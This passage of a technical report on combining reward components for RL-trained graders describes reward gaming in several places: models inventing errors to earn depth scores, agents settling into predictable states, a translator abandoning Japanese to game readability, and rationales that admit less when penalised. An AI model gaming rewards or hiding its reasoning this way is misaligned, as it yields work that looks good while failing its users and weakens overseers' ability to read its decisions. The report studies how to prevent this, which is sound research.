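Switching from the product to this gate only makes B and C swap places. The gate makes sense only if finding the right step is worthless when the grade is wrong, which is hard to defend in C's case. It might be better here to reward depth only when the location is right. That gives A 2.6, C 2.3, B 1 and D 0.5. It removes B's reward for writing at length about an error that doesn't exist, without lowering the scores of A or C.

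A gate can guarantee that correct answers score higher than wrong ones without keeping the auxiliary weights tiny. *StructReward* (2026), a method for training models to reason about images, gives 0.10 for format and 0.25 for a correct answer. If the answer is correct, it also gives up to about 0.86 for steps that match a reference solution, more than three times the reward for the answer itself. A wrong answer therefore scores at most 0.10, while a correct one scores at least 0.25 even if none of its steps match.

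To fix the search model, Verma used a smoother gate. It multiplies the auxiliary terms by $f\sigma(f)$, where $f$ measures how well the answer overlaps with the reference and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when $f$ is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that the model stopped sacrificing accuracy to earn the auxiliary rewards. However, a later comparison run without the gate did worse but didn't collapse, so the gate probably wasn't all that kept training stable. Verma also warns that if correct answers are very rare, a gate almost always withholds the auxiliary rewards, so the model can't learn from them.

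Negative scores behind a gate cause a less obvious problem. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *R²-Write*, trained a model to revise its own writing. A judge compares the final text with a good reference and gives $R_a$, which is 1 for a better text, 0.5 for an equal one and 0 for a worse one. Another score, $R_p$, runs from −1 to +1 and rates the model's reflections along the way. A reflection earns +1 only if it finds a real problem, proposes a suitable revision and leads to that revision in the final text. Otherwise it earns −1. The total is

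$$R = \begin{cases} \alpha R_a + (1-\alpha)R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0 \\ R_a & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The gate stops the model from earning points for good reflections that lead to a bad text. But when $\alpha$ is below two thirds, it can also score a better text below a worse one. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, for example, a text as good as the reference but with useless reflections gets $0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1$, while a worse text gets 0. Damani and colleagues point out the same danger in multiplying components, where a model can lose reward by being correct more often if the quality score can go negative. Rescaling the gated score to run from 0 to 1 avoids this.

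The process reward seems to have helped. On a writing benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 83.8 with it and 82.2 without it, and its reasoning became about 20% shorter. On a translation benchmark, accuracy rose by 0.3 points, while fluency and appropriateness fell by 0.1 or less. The gain is evidence for scoring the reflections, but it doesn't show whether gating them helped, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the gate with an ungated sum.

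### Bands set by a checker

A hard gate ignores differences among the rollouts that fail it. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, keep those differences but confine them to a narrow range. Their method, HERO, trains models to solve mathematics problems. A rule-based checker accepts or rejects each answer, and a reward model gives it a finer score. HERO rescales the finer scores separately among the accepted and the rejected answers, so that in each set the lowest becomes $u = 0$ and the highest $u = 1$. Leaving aside an extra weight for each problem, the reward is

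$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if it rejects} \end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 0.05, accepted answers score between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05. These ranges can't overlap, so an accepted answer always ranks above a rejected one, but the model still gets a signal when every answer in the group is wrong.

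Tao and colleagues compared this with simpler rewards on a 4-billion-parameter model. The first column averages four tests whose answers are easy to check, and the second covers 250 problems whose answers are hard to check by rule. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and the fourth row omits this weighting.

| Reward | Easy to check | Hard to check |
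|---|---|---|
| Checker only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Reward model only | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| Best of three weighted sums | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| HERO without extra weighting | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The fourth row gives the fairest comparison of bands with sums. Bands score 2.1 points higher on the easy tests and 8 points higher on the hard one, which is 20 more problems out of 250. That gain is useful, but it comes from models trained to solve problems, and a grader might not improve as much. In another experiment, finer scores for rejected answers alone helped more than finer scores for accepted answers alone. This counts against hard gates, which discard the differences among rejected answers.

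However, bands don't correct a bad judge's mistakes. If the checker is an exact match on the grade and the depth judge supplies the finer scores, B gets 1.05, A 0.95, C 0.05 and D −0.05. B beats A by the full width of the band, even if the judge scored it only slightly higher. With the expert's step as the checker, C gets 1.05, A 0.95, B 0.05 and D −0.05, which at least confines the judge's mistake to the lower band.

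### Separate training streams

The alternative to combining the scores is to train on them separately. *OmniVerifier-M1* tests this on models that decide whether an image matches its description and, if it doesn't, show what is wrong. The starting point is a joint reward. For an image that matches, the model earns 1 for accepting it. For a faulty image, the reward is a product:

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\hat{v} = v] \cdot r_{\text{loc}}$$

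where $\hat{v}$ is the model's verdict, $v$ is the correct one and $r_{\text{loc}}$ scores the reason for rejecting the image. There is also a small requirement on format.

The researchers first tried two kinds of reason. In one, the model draws a box around the fault and earns $r_{\text{loc}} = 1$ if the box's overlap with the reference box (IoU) reaches 0.6. In the other, it writes an explanation, and a 4-billion-parameter language model judges whether this means the same as a reference explanation. On ViVerBench, a test of verdicts on images, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 0.672 after training with boxes and 0.670 with text, up from 0.654. OmniVerifier 7B reached 0.661 with boxes and 0.662 with text. The two methods are effectively tied on accuracy, though the researchers conclude that boxes are better.

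Scoring a box takes 0.021 milliseconds instead of 20.2, although a whole training step is only about a fifth faster. Box scoring also doesn't use a language model judge that the trained model could learn to exploit. As with step numbers, a model can still mark the right place for the wrong reason. The comparison also used a small judge, so it is a weak test of what written explanations could do.

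The case for separating the rewards starts from the product. If the model wrongly accepts a faulty image, it earns nothing for locating the fault and learns nothing about where to look. Let $g$ be the update that a rollout would contribute to localisation if the reward always paid for it, and let $p$ be the chance of a correct verdict. Under the joint reward, the contribution is $g$ with probability $p$ and zero otherwise. If the verdict is independent of $g$, then

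$$\mathbb{E}[g_{\text{joint}}] = p\,\mathbb{E}[g], \qquad \text{Var}(g_{\text{joint}}) = p\,\text{Var}(g) + p(1-p)\,\lVert\mathbb{E}[g]\rVert^2$$

The average update is multiplied by $p$, and the gaps add noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (the squared average divided by the variance) is at most $p$ times what it would be otherwise. At $p = 0.65$, training would need at least 1.5 times as many rollouts for an equally clear signal.

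The algebra is right, but we can't tell from it how much this matters in training. The researchers worry that $p$ is close to zero early on, but a model that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time on balanced data, and theirs started at about 0.65. On faulty images alone, $p$ could be lower, since graders tend to be lenient. Independence is also doubtful, because a model is probably more likely to reject an image when it has seen the fault. The derivation also leaves out the normalisation within groups that GRPO and related methods apply.

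The joint reward has another defect, which may matter as much. It pushes graders towards leniency, and they are already too lenient. Suppose the model thinks an image is faulty with probability $q$ and could draw a good enough box with probability $b$. The expected reward is $qb$ for rejecting the image and $1-q$ for accepting it, so rejecting is better only if $q > 1/(1+b)$. Before training, Qwen3-VL 8B located 37.5% of the faults in a set of synthetic images. At that rate, it would maximise its expected reward by accepting an image unless it was at least 73% sure that something was wrong.

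To separate the rewards, the researchers copy every faulty image. The original set trains only the verdict, and the copies train only the localisation. They measured verdicts on ViVerBench, and localisation on 200 synthetic and 200 real faulty images kept out of training. These are the results for Qwen3-VL 8B:

| Training | Verdicts | Faults located, synthetic | Faults located, real |
|---|---|---|---|
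| None | 0.654 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| Joint reward | 0.671 | 0.665 | 0.605 |
| Separate streams | 0.680 | 0.780 | 0.725 |

For verdicts, separation adds less than a percentage point to the joint reward's gain of 1.7 points, and the other model gained 0.7 points from separation. Differences this small could easily change with another training run. Scores on some tasks also fell despite the average gain. On mazes, Qwen3-VL 8B scored 0.420 before training, 0.458 with the joint reward and 0.380 with separate streams. Separate streams help much more with localisation, adding about 12 points on both kinds of image and more than 16 on the other model. These gains are too large to be explained by a lucky selection of test images.

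The copies make each batch 50% larger, so the team also compared the two methods at equal batch sizes, and the differences hardly changed. Both models are small, and the researchers expect the joint reward to harm larger models somewhat less because they get more verdicts right from the start.

Separating the streams removes the link between the parts of a grading. The localisation stream would reward C for finding step 2 whatever grade it gave, which seems fair to C. But every submission in that stream has an error, so the model never loses reward there by reporting one. It could learn to find the error when the task implies that there is one, and still accept the same submission when asked for a verdict. Neither stream gives extra reward for getting both the verdict and the location right, although a student or teacher will receive them together. Developers who separate the streams should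 therefore also test complete gradings and count as correct only those with the right verdict and the right location.

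## How normalisation and weights decide which component is learned

Under GRPO, a component affects training only if its scores differ between rollouts for the same submission. How much it counts therefore depends on both its weight in the sum and how widely its scores vary across those rollouts.

### Why the most variable component dominates

Take a weighted sum $R = \sum_k w_k r_k$. For one rollout, let $z_k = (r_k - \mu_k)/\sigma_k$ be its score on component $k$, measured in standard deviations from the group's mean. The GRPO advantage is then

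$$A = \frac{R - \mu_R}{\sigma_R} = \sum_k \frac{w_k \sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\, z_k$$

All components share $\sigma_R$, so the influence of component $k$ is proportional to $w_k\sigma_k$, its weight times its spread. If depth scores vary four times as much as grade scores and both have a weight of 1, a typical difference in depth counts four times as much as a typical difference in grade. A developer would probably notice that marks out of 100 outweigh a score between 0 and 1, but could more easily miss that one judge uses its whole scale while another scores almost everything between 0.7 and 0.8.

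Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, express the same problem as a correlation between each component and the advantage. With the weights already included in the scores, it is

$$\text{Corr}(r_k, A) = \frac{\sigma_k^2 + \sum_{j \neq k}\text{Cov}(r_k, r_j)}{\sigma_k\,\sigma_R}$$

For uncorrelated components, this reduces to $\sigma_k/\sigma_R$. If two such components have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of 5.1 and their correlations with it are 0.20 and 0.98, so the first component would have almost no influence on training.

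MO-GRPO divides each reward component by its standard deviation within the group before adding the components together. Rescaling a component then no longer changes the advantage, and if the $K$ components are uncorrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{K}$ with the advantage.

The first test of this used an artificial problem with 50 possible actions and three rewards. All three rewards reflected the same underlying value of each action, but their noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. Here the component with the largest spread was the least informative, which can also happen when a component comes from an erratic judge.

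They then trained small models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy (BLEURT) and one for readability. GPT-4o-mini compared the results with the untrained model's translations.

| Model and training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |
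| Qwen, untrained | 0.67 | 0.66 | 50.0% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |

Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, so GRPO optimised for readability. The Llama model avoided difficult Japanese words until it stopped writing Japanese, and one of its English sentences received a Japanese readability score of 0.99. MO-GRPO prevented this. MO-GRPO's high preference rates are harder to explain, because the Qwen model's two scores hardly changed. GPT-4o-mini's preferences evidently depended on something that neither reward measures.

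### When a small weight stops being small

When the main component doesn't vary within a group, dividing by the standard deviation of the total can turn tiny differences in a minor component into large advantages. Suppose all four rollouts give the same wrong grade and name the same wrong step, and the depth judge scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. Their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. These would be the same with a depth weight of 1 or 0.01, because the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Keeping the weight small enough that depth can't outweigh a better grade doesn't help here, because all four grades are the same.

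Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows that dividing by the standard deviation can make a small extra reward derail training. The experiments trained agents to complete household tasks in a text-based simulation, with a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Many groups contained only failures, so the prediction reward supplied most of the variation. Runs with its coefficient set to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all collapsed, ending with success rates of 1% or less. The collapsed agents predicted their observations almost perfectly because they had settled into situations where nothing unexpected happened. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to the level reached without the prediction reward.

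Another remedy is to skip such groups. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) drops every group whose rollouts all have the same correctness score before calling the judge that scores the reasoning, which halves the cost of the judge. For a grader, however, this would discard groups in which every rollout gives the same grade but only some find the error, which are the groups where a location reward is most useful.

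### Normalising each component separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, arrive at nearly the same method as MO-GRPO from a different complaint. Their example has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If the rollouts have totals of 0 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the second rollout now satisfies both criteria instead of one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$. The population version used elsewhere in this report gives −1 and +1 in both cases.)

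GDPO, short for Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each component before adding them:

$$A_{\text{sum}} = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_k - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \hat{A} = \frac{A_{\text{sum}} - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}$$

The first formula uses means and standard deviations calculated over the group, and the second uses ones calculated over all the rollouts in the batch. In the example, totals of 0 and 1 still give ∓0.71 after the first step, but totals of 0 and 2 give ∓1.41.

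The second step keeps the updates from growing as a developer adds components, and Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed without it. Since the sums in every group average zero, the step only multiplies all the advantages in the batch by a common factor, which depends on how many groups have any variation. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that, with a single reward, if only a quarter of the groups vary, the advantages in those groups double.

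A normalisation factor shared across the batch also keeps the effect of a small weight small. In the group where only depth varied, a depth weight of 0.01 would produce small advantages, provided grades or locations vary in other groups.

GRPO's treatment of equal totals is less clearly a fault. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that once the other rollouts are fixed, GRPO's advantage depends on a rollout's scores only through their sum. They present this as a loss of information and report that decoupled normalisation works better for training image-captioning models. But a developer who writes a weighted sum has already said that rollouts with equal totals are equally good. Under GRPO, the weights set how much a point on one component is worth relative to a point on another, while under GDPO they set the relative worth of a standard deviation on each, so the developer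 has to know which is intended.

### The four gradings again

With equal weights, the two methods give the following advantages for the gradings of $x^2 = 3x$. The "rescaled" column divides the sum by its own standard deviation, as if this group were the whole batch.

| Rollout | Grade | Location | Depth | Decoupled sum | Rescaled | GRPO on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right grade, right step | +1.00 | +1.00 | −0.09 | +1.91 | +0.90 | +1.00 |
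| B: right grade, invented error | +1.00 | −1.00 | +1.03 | +1.03 | +0.48 | +0.03 |
| C: too harsh, right step | −1.00 | +1.00 | +0.65 | +0.65 | +0.31 | +0.59 |
| D: too lenient, no error found | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.59 | −3.59 | −1.69 | −1.63 |

B now beats C, although the scores and weights have not changed. The standard deviations are 0.25 for grade, 0.5 for location and 0.27 for depth, so decoupled normalisation multiplies the scores by 4, 2 and 3.7. C's one-point lead in location becomes 2, while B's leads of 0.5 in grade and 0.1 in depth become 2.37 in total. Raising the location weight above 1.19 would put C back in front.

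These multipliers change from one submission to the next. If C and D had missed the grade by a full point instead of half a point, their grade scores would have been 0, the standard deviation would have been 0.5 and the multiplier 2. Their normalised grade scores would still have been −1, so they would have received the same penalty for a larger mistake.

Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* that such shifts matter mainly for continuous scores. With four rollouts, a binary score that varies within the group has a sample standard deviation of either 0.50 or 0.58. The range is wider in larger groups. With 16 rollouts, the standard deviation is about half as large when one succeeds as when eight do, so the effective weight roughly doubles.

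*RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's updates that rises as the variance of the reward falls. Decoupled normalisation exposes each reward component to this problem separately. If a depth judge scores four rationales between 0.50 and 0.53, the differences may be meaningless, but normalisation gives these scores the same total influence as scores between 0.2 and 0.9.

Correlation between the components matters as well. The formula from *MO-GRPO* gives these correlations with the advantage:

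| Component | Standard deviation | GRPO on the sum | Decoupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Location | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Depth | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

Under GRPO, the advantage follows location most closely because location has the largest spread. Decoupling removes that effect, but the advantage then follows depth most closely. Depth scores partly agree with both the grade and location scores, so the sum counts what they share more than once. This is unfortunate in this group because the depth judge is the one that overrated B's invented error.

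### Tests on tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained models to do tasks, not to grade them. In their first experiment, models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters learned to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs, the smaller model reached 32.8% accuracy with GDPO, compared with 30.2% with GRPO, and formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3%. The larger model gained 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in correct formatting. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, the change that had worked for Wang's agents, but the smaller model never learned the format. Without that division, a reward with a range of six points can easily outweigh a reward with a range of one.

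The mathematics experiments combined a reward for the right answer with a reward for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to learn. Under both GRPO and GDPO, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned nearly all of it within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO, but began to fall again under GRPO after about 400 steps.

On a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the weight on length from 1 had a clear effect only when the weight reached 0.25. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 points under either method. For GRPO, part of the reason may be the cancellation described above. When every answer to a problem is wrong, only length varies, so its weight cancels out. That can't explain the GDPO result. A simpler possibility is that with a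 smaller weight, a model learns brevity more slowly but still earns enough reward from it to learn it.

Paying the length reward only for correct answers worked better. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | AIME accuracy | Over-long answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
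| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

On AIME, the gate added 3.1 points of accuracy under GRPO and 4.6 under GDPO, and switching from GRPO to GDPO added about as much. Only the combination beat the untrained model. Over-long answers became more common, though there were still far fewer than before training. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 4.6 points is between one and two problems, and on the other four tests the gate changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Once the gate was in place, lowering the length weight steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as expected.

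On programming problems, GDPO with two rewards had a test pass rate 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and fewer of its answers were too long.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) ran their own comparison in *CorrGRPO*, using seven rewards on programming, and found less difference. The scores below are average pass rates over four benchmarks.

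| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

GDPO was clearly ahead only on the largest model. CorrGRPO, the paper's own method, changes only the number that GRPO divides by, replacing the covariances between components with correlations. It leaves the sum unchanged, so it would keep C ahead of B. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, so the last column deserves some caution, but the near tie between GRPO and GDPO doesn't depend on that column.

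### Four runs that failed

Verma got much worse results with the search model and its five-part reward. None of the four training runs that normalised components separately within each group beat the gated sum.

| Run | Components | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | The five original ones | Failed |
| G2 | Scores for search strategy | Unstable, then crashed |
| G3 | Strategy scores behind a gate | No learning; out of memory at about step 213 |
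| G4 | Scores for the added value of each search | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma also calls this method GDPO and warns readers not to confuse it with NVIDIA's. But both versions are based on the same idea, so the disagreement needs explaining.

One likely reason is the number of components. If they are uncorrelated and equally weighted, the correlation between correctness and the advantage is 0.71 with two components and 0.45 with five. With five, the advantage mostly reflects the other four components, which fits Verma's diagnosis that the correctness signal is diluted.

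The components may also have opposed each other. Components cancel only when they pull in opposite directions, and a penalty on searching does this if finding the answer takes more searches. Components that rise together reinforce each other when added, so Verma's explanation, correlation in general, is too broad. Liu and colleagues overlook a case of cancellation in their own argument. They state that GDPO would give non-zero advantages to three rollouts that score 1, 1 and 0 on one reward and 0, 0 and 1 on another, but with equal weights the normalised scores cancel exactly and every advantage is zero.

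The comparison is also uneven because G1 had no gate, while the reward it lost to did, so the result may reflect gating more than normalisation. G3 had a gate, but it used different components and ran out of memory. Verma did not record the best scores of G1 and G2. These four runs are a reasonable warning against giving many minor components equal influence, but they are weak evidence against normalising two or three important ones.

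The two sides agree on gating. Verma recommends first making the auxiliary components depend on correctness, then logging the variance of each one, and normalising an auxiliary component only if its variance overwhelms the main reward. *AdaGuard* (2026), which trains a judge to check whether text complies with safety policies, combines gating and normalisation differently. It multiplies the score for reasoning quality into the correctness reward, then normalises the result separately from the format reward, so the reasoning score never becomes a separate component with equal influence.

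### Removing the overlap between components

A developer could try to stop correlated components from counting more than once by removing the correlation before adding them. Olaleye and colleagues do this with whitening, which transforms the normalised scores into uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals. In a tool-calling task with four rewards, they estimate that overlap between components accounted for 57% of the variance of an ordinary sum of normalised scores.

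Whitening raised the training reward by 3.8% over GDPO with three rewards and 3.9% with four, and it did so in all ten pairs of runs. Accuracy on held-out tasks was slightly lower with three rewards and 0.03 lower with four. The method also normalises over the whole batch instead of each group, so the increase in training reward may not come from whitening alone.

Whitening can even reverse a reward. For two components with weights $a > b$, the lighter one gets a negative weight when their correlation exceeds

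$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2 + b^2}$$

With weights of 1 and 0.3, the correlation threshold is 0.55. In a mathematics run with these weights, correctness and format had a correlation of about 0.98, and the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. A grader that usually gives the right grade when it finds the error would also be at risk, because its grade and location scores could easily have a correlation above 0.55. A lightly weighted location reward would then teach it to name the wrong step.

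### Changing the weights during training

Fixed weights also can't respond to components that the model learns at different speeds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RadReason*, adjust them according to current performance. Their grader compares a generated radiology report with a reference report and counts six types of error, such as a missed finding or a wrong location. At regular intervals, training computes the F1 score for each type and sets its weight to

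$$w_j = 1 + \frac{\exp(\alpha\Delta_j)}{\sum_k \exp(\alpha\Delta_k)}, \qquad \Delta_j = \overline{F1} - F1_j$$

where $\overline{F1}$ is the average over the six types and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights respond. If five types have an F1 of 0.8, one has 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 5, the weak type gets a weight of 1.60 and the others get 1.08. The weights always lie between 1 and 2, so no type can ever count twice as much as another.

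Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, measures agreement with radiologists on 200 pairs of reports. The last column shows results with an added method that adjusts the size of updates based on how difficult each report seems.

| Error type | GRPO | With reweighting | With both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong location | 0.461 | 0.533 | 0.473 |
| Omitted comparison | 0.194 | 0.317 | 0.238 |
| Wrong severity | 0.571 | 0.450 | 0.570 |
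| Total errors | 0.690 | 0.698 | 0.730 |

Reweighting helped with two types and hurt one badly, while the other three changed by less than 0.01 and the total barely moved. Adding the second method then undid most of these changes, which suggests that much of the variation between columns is chance. RL mattered far more, since SFT alone reached only 0.495 on the total.

Increasing the weight on a rare error type also doesn't help if every rollout misses the error, because all the rollouts then get the same score for that type. Adding training examples with that error, or sampling more rollouts per report, would make it more likely that some rollouts catch it and score differently, which the weight could then amplify.

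*JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines adaptive weights with GDPO. Its 14-billion-parameter judge picks the better of two answers after writing out a discussion among several imagined evaluators. The four reward components cover the verdict, the quality of the discussion, the decision whether to hold one, and the format. The model mastered the format within about 50 steps, while the others took much longer. Each component therefore has a target score, and its weight changes in proportion to the gap between the target and the current average. The weight rises quickly when the average is below the target and falls slowly when it is above, within fixed limits.

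Once every rollout has the right format, the format component no longer affects the GDPO update, whatever its weight. The adaptive weight matters just before that point, when format failures are rare. Normalisation magnifies rare outcomes, so a single format failure among 16 rollouts receives a larger penalty, before weighting, than a wrong verdict in an evenly divided group. Lowering the format weight keeps these failures from dominating the update. Qian and colleagues report that adaptive weights work better than fixed ones. However, the adaptive rule relies on the assumption that a low score means the model has more to learn. If the discussion score stays low because its scorer is unreliable, the rule keeps raising the weight of the least trustworthy component until it reaches the limit.

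## How a grader gains on one criterion and loses on another

Changing the weights adjusts how much each component counts, but a component can still reward a habit that makes another part of the grading worse. The table lists five such habits. "Shown" means researchers have observed the trade-off in trained models, and "predicted" means it follows from the reward but has at most indirect evidence.

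| What the grader does | What rewards it | What gets worse | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becomes harsher | The verdict component, when most training examples are flawed | Acceptance of valid work | Shown in graders |
| Reports many errors so that one is right | Location or coverage scores that barely penalise false alarms | Reliability of each reported error | Predicted |
| Writes longer to look deeper | A judge's score for depth | Readability, and probably accuracy | Growth in length shown, padding predicted |
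| Settles on middle grades | Distance or near-miss credit | Telling the best and worst work apart | Predicted under RL, seen in graders without it |
| Admits less in the rationale | A penalty or judge applied to the text | The rationale as evidence of how the grader decided | Shown in other models, predicted for graders |

### Catching more errors by rejecting more

The best evidence on harshness comes from Kong and colleagues, who built their proof grader in stages from Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open model. They tested each stage on the same 94 proofs, none of which they had used in training. In the table, the second and third rows compare two rewards, and each later row adds one change to the row above it.

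| Grader | TPR | TNR | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| RL on the verdict alone | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| RL on the verdict and rationale | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| More hard proofs, mostly flawed | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| Valid proofs added | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Acceptance only if eight passes agree | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

RL on the verdict alone raised balanced F1 by about 5 points, but the grader also became harsher, rejecting more of the flawed proofs and accepting fewer of the valid ones. The training data probably caused much of this. The team had picked proofs on which a model's repeated verdicts disagreed, and many of those contained errors. When a grader is uncertain about a proof, it gets the most reward by giving the verdict that is more common in training.

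For the third row, the meta-verifier, which sees the expert's annotations, set the reward:

- 1 for accepting a valid proof, or for rejecting a flawed one with all the relevant errors and no serious false alarm
- 0.75 for a rejection that finds the main error but misses smaller ones or adds a few false alarms
- 0.5 for a rejection with weak or wrong reasons
- 0 for the wrong verdict

This reward should make an unsure grader more lenient, for the same reason as the joint reward for image graders. Rejecting a proof has the higher expected reward only if the grader's estimated probability that the proof is flawed is above $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the expected reward for a correct rejection. With a reward for the verdict alone, $m$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. Under this reward, $m$ is 0.5 if the grader can't explain what is wrong, and the threshold rises to 0.67. Yet TNR rose by 4.8 points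 and TPR hardly moved, which suggests the grader got better at finding errors, if the difference is real.

Neither reward got the grader to again accept the valid proofs it had started to reject. Adding more hard proofs made this worse because most of them were flawed, and the grader then rejected more than 40% of valid proofs. Its balanced F1 was 66.4, the same as after training on the verdict alone, although the two graders behaved quite differently.

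Kong and colleagues fixed this by adding about 1,200 valid proofs to the roughly 2,000 annotated ones in the training set, which made at least 37.5% of its proofs valid. To produce the new proofs, they had models repair flawed ones using the experts' corrections, then kept the repaired proofs that strong models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 accepted. TPR rose by 24.6 points and TNR fell by only 2.8.

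The change of reward couldn't do this because both versions gave 1 for accepting a valid proof and 0 for rejecting it. Training included too few valid proofs for rejecting them to reduce the grader's total reward much. Tripling the reward on valid proofs wouldn't have helped either, because GRPO's normalisation cancels any factor that all the rollouts for a proof share. A developer has to train on valid work more often, or give it more weight after computing the advantages. The table doesn't include a grader trained with the repaired proofs but without the extra hard ones, so it's unclear whether the improvement needed both.

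The last change uses more computation instead of more training. The grader reads each proof eight times and rejects it if any reading results in a rejection. If the readings were independent, a grader that accepts 81.4% of valid proofs on each reading would accept only 19% of them after eight. It actually accepted 79.4%, so the readings must almost always agree about valid proofs. They disagree more often about flawed proofs, which is why a single rejection is worth acting on.

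### How much 94 proofs can show

Kong and colleagues don't say how many of the 94 proofs were valid. But if each proof got one final verdict in the last row, only one split fits the two percentages: 27 of 34 valid proofs accepted and 51 of 60 flawed ones rejected. Each valid proof then accounts for 2.9 points of TPR, and each flawed proof for 1.7 points of TNR. The shifts look smaller when converted into proofs. They can include fractions of a proof because the other rows seem to average several passes.

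| Change | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reward, compared with no training | −3.6 | +9.4 |
| Rationale reward, compared with verdict reward | +0.2 | +2.9 |
| More hard proofs | −3.2 | +4.6 |
| Valid proofs added | +8.4 | −1.7 |
| Eight passes | −0.7 | +4.8 |

The advantage of rewarding the rationale is about three proofs. Even if only three verdicts changed and all three improved, three changes would go the same way by chance a quarter of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the effect of adding valid proofs, which is about eight proofs out of 34, or for the whole pipeline's gain of 20 flawed proofs out of 60. Training the same grader again could also give somewhat different numbers, and the table doesn't report that variation.

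These figures also can't be compared with the scores on the full benchmark of 888 proofs, where the same untrained model had a TPR of 95.2 and a TNR of 38.7. The 94 proofs may be harder. The pipeline's graders also receive a reference solution, which the benchmark doesn't provide, and this could make them stricter with proofs that take a different approach.

### Strict about the wrong things

A harsher grader doesn't necessarily understand proofs better. Kong and colleagues ran the full benchmark on eleven models that were current in mid-2026. Their stricter count, which also checks the reasons, lowered average balanced F1 by 9.0 points. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which fell from 74.1 to 65.1, took the lead from GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, which fell from 76.0 to 64.9.

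The errors of two of these models show how differently graders can fail.

| | GPT-5.5, highest effort | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs rejected | 95 | 17 |
| Of these, for being too strict | 94 | 12 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 112 | 251 |
| Of these, with an unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 caught far more errors, but nearly all of its wrong rejections were over trivial matters. For example, a grader might reject a valid stability argument because it uses a standard approximation without repeating the routine derivation. GPT-5.5 also accepted 51 proofs that gave no argument for a step that needed one. Making it stricter in general would reduce the 112 wrong acceptances but add to the 95 wrong rejections.

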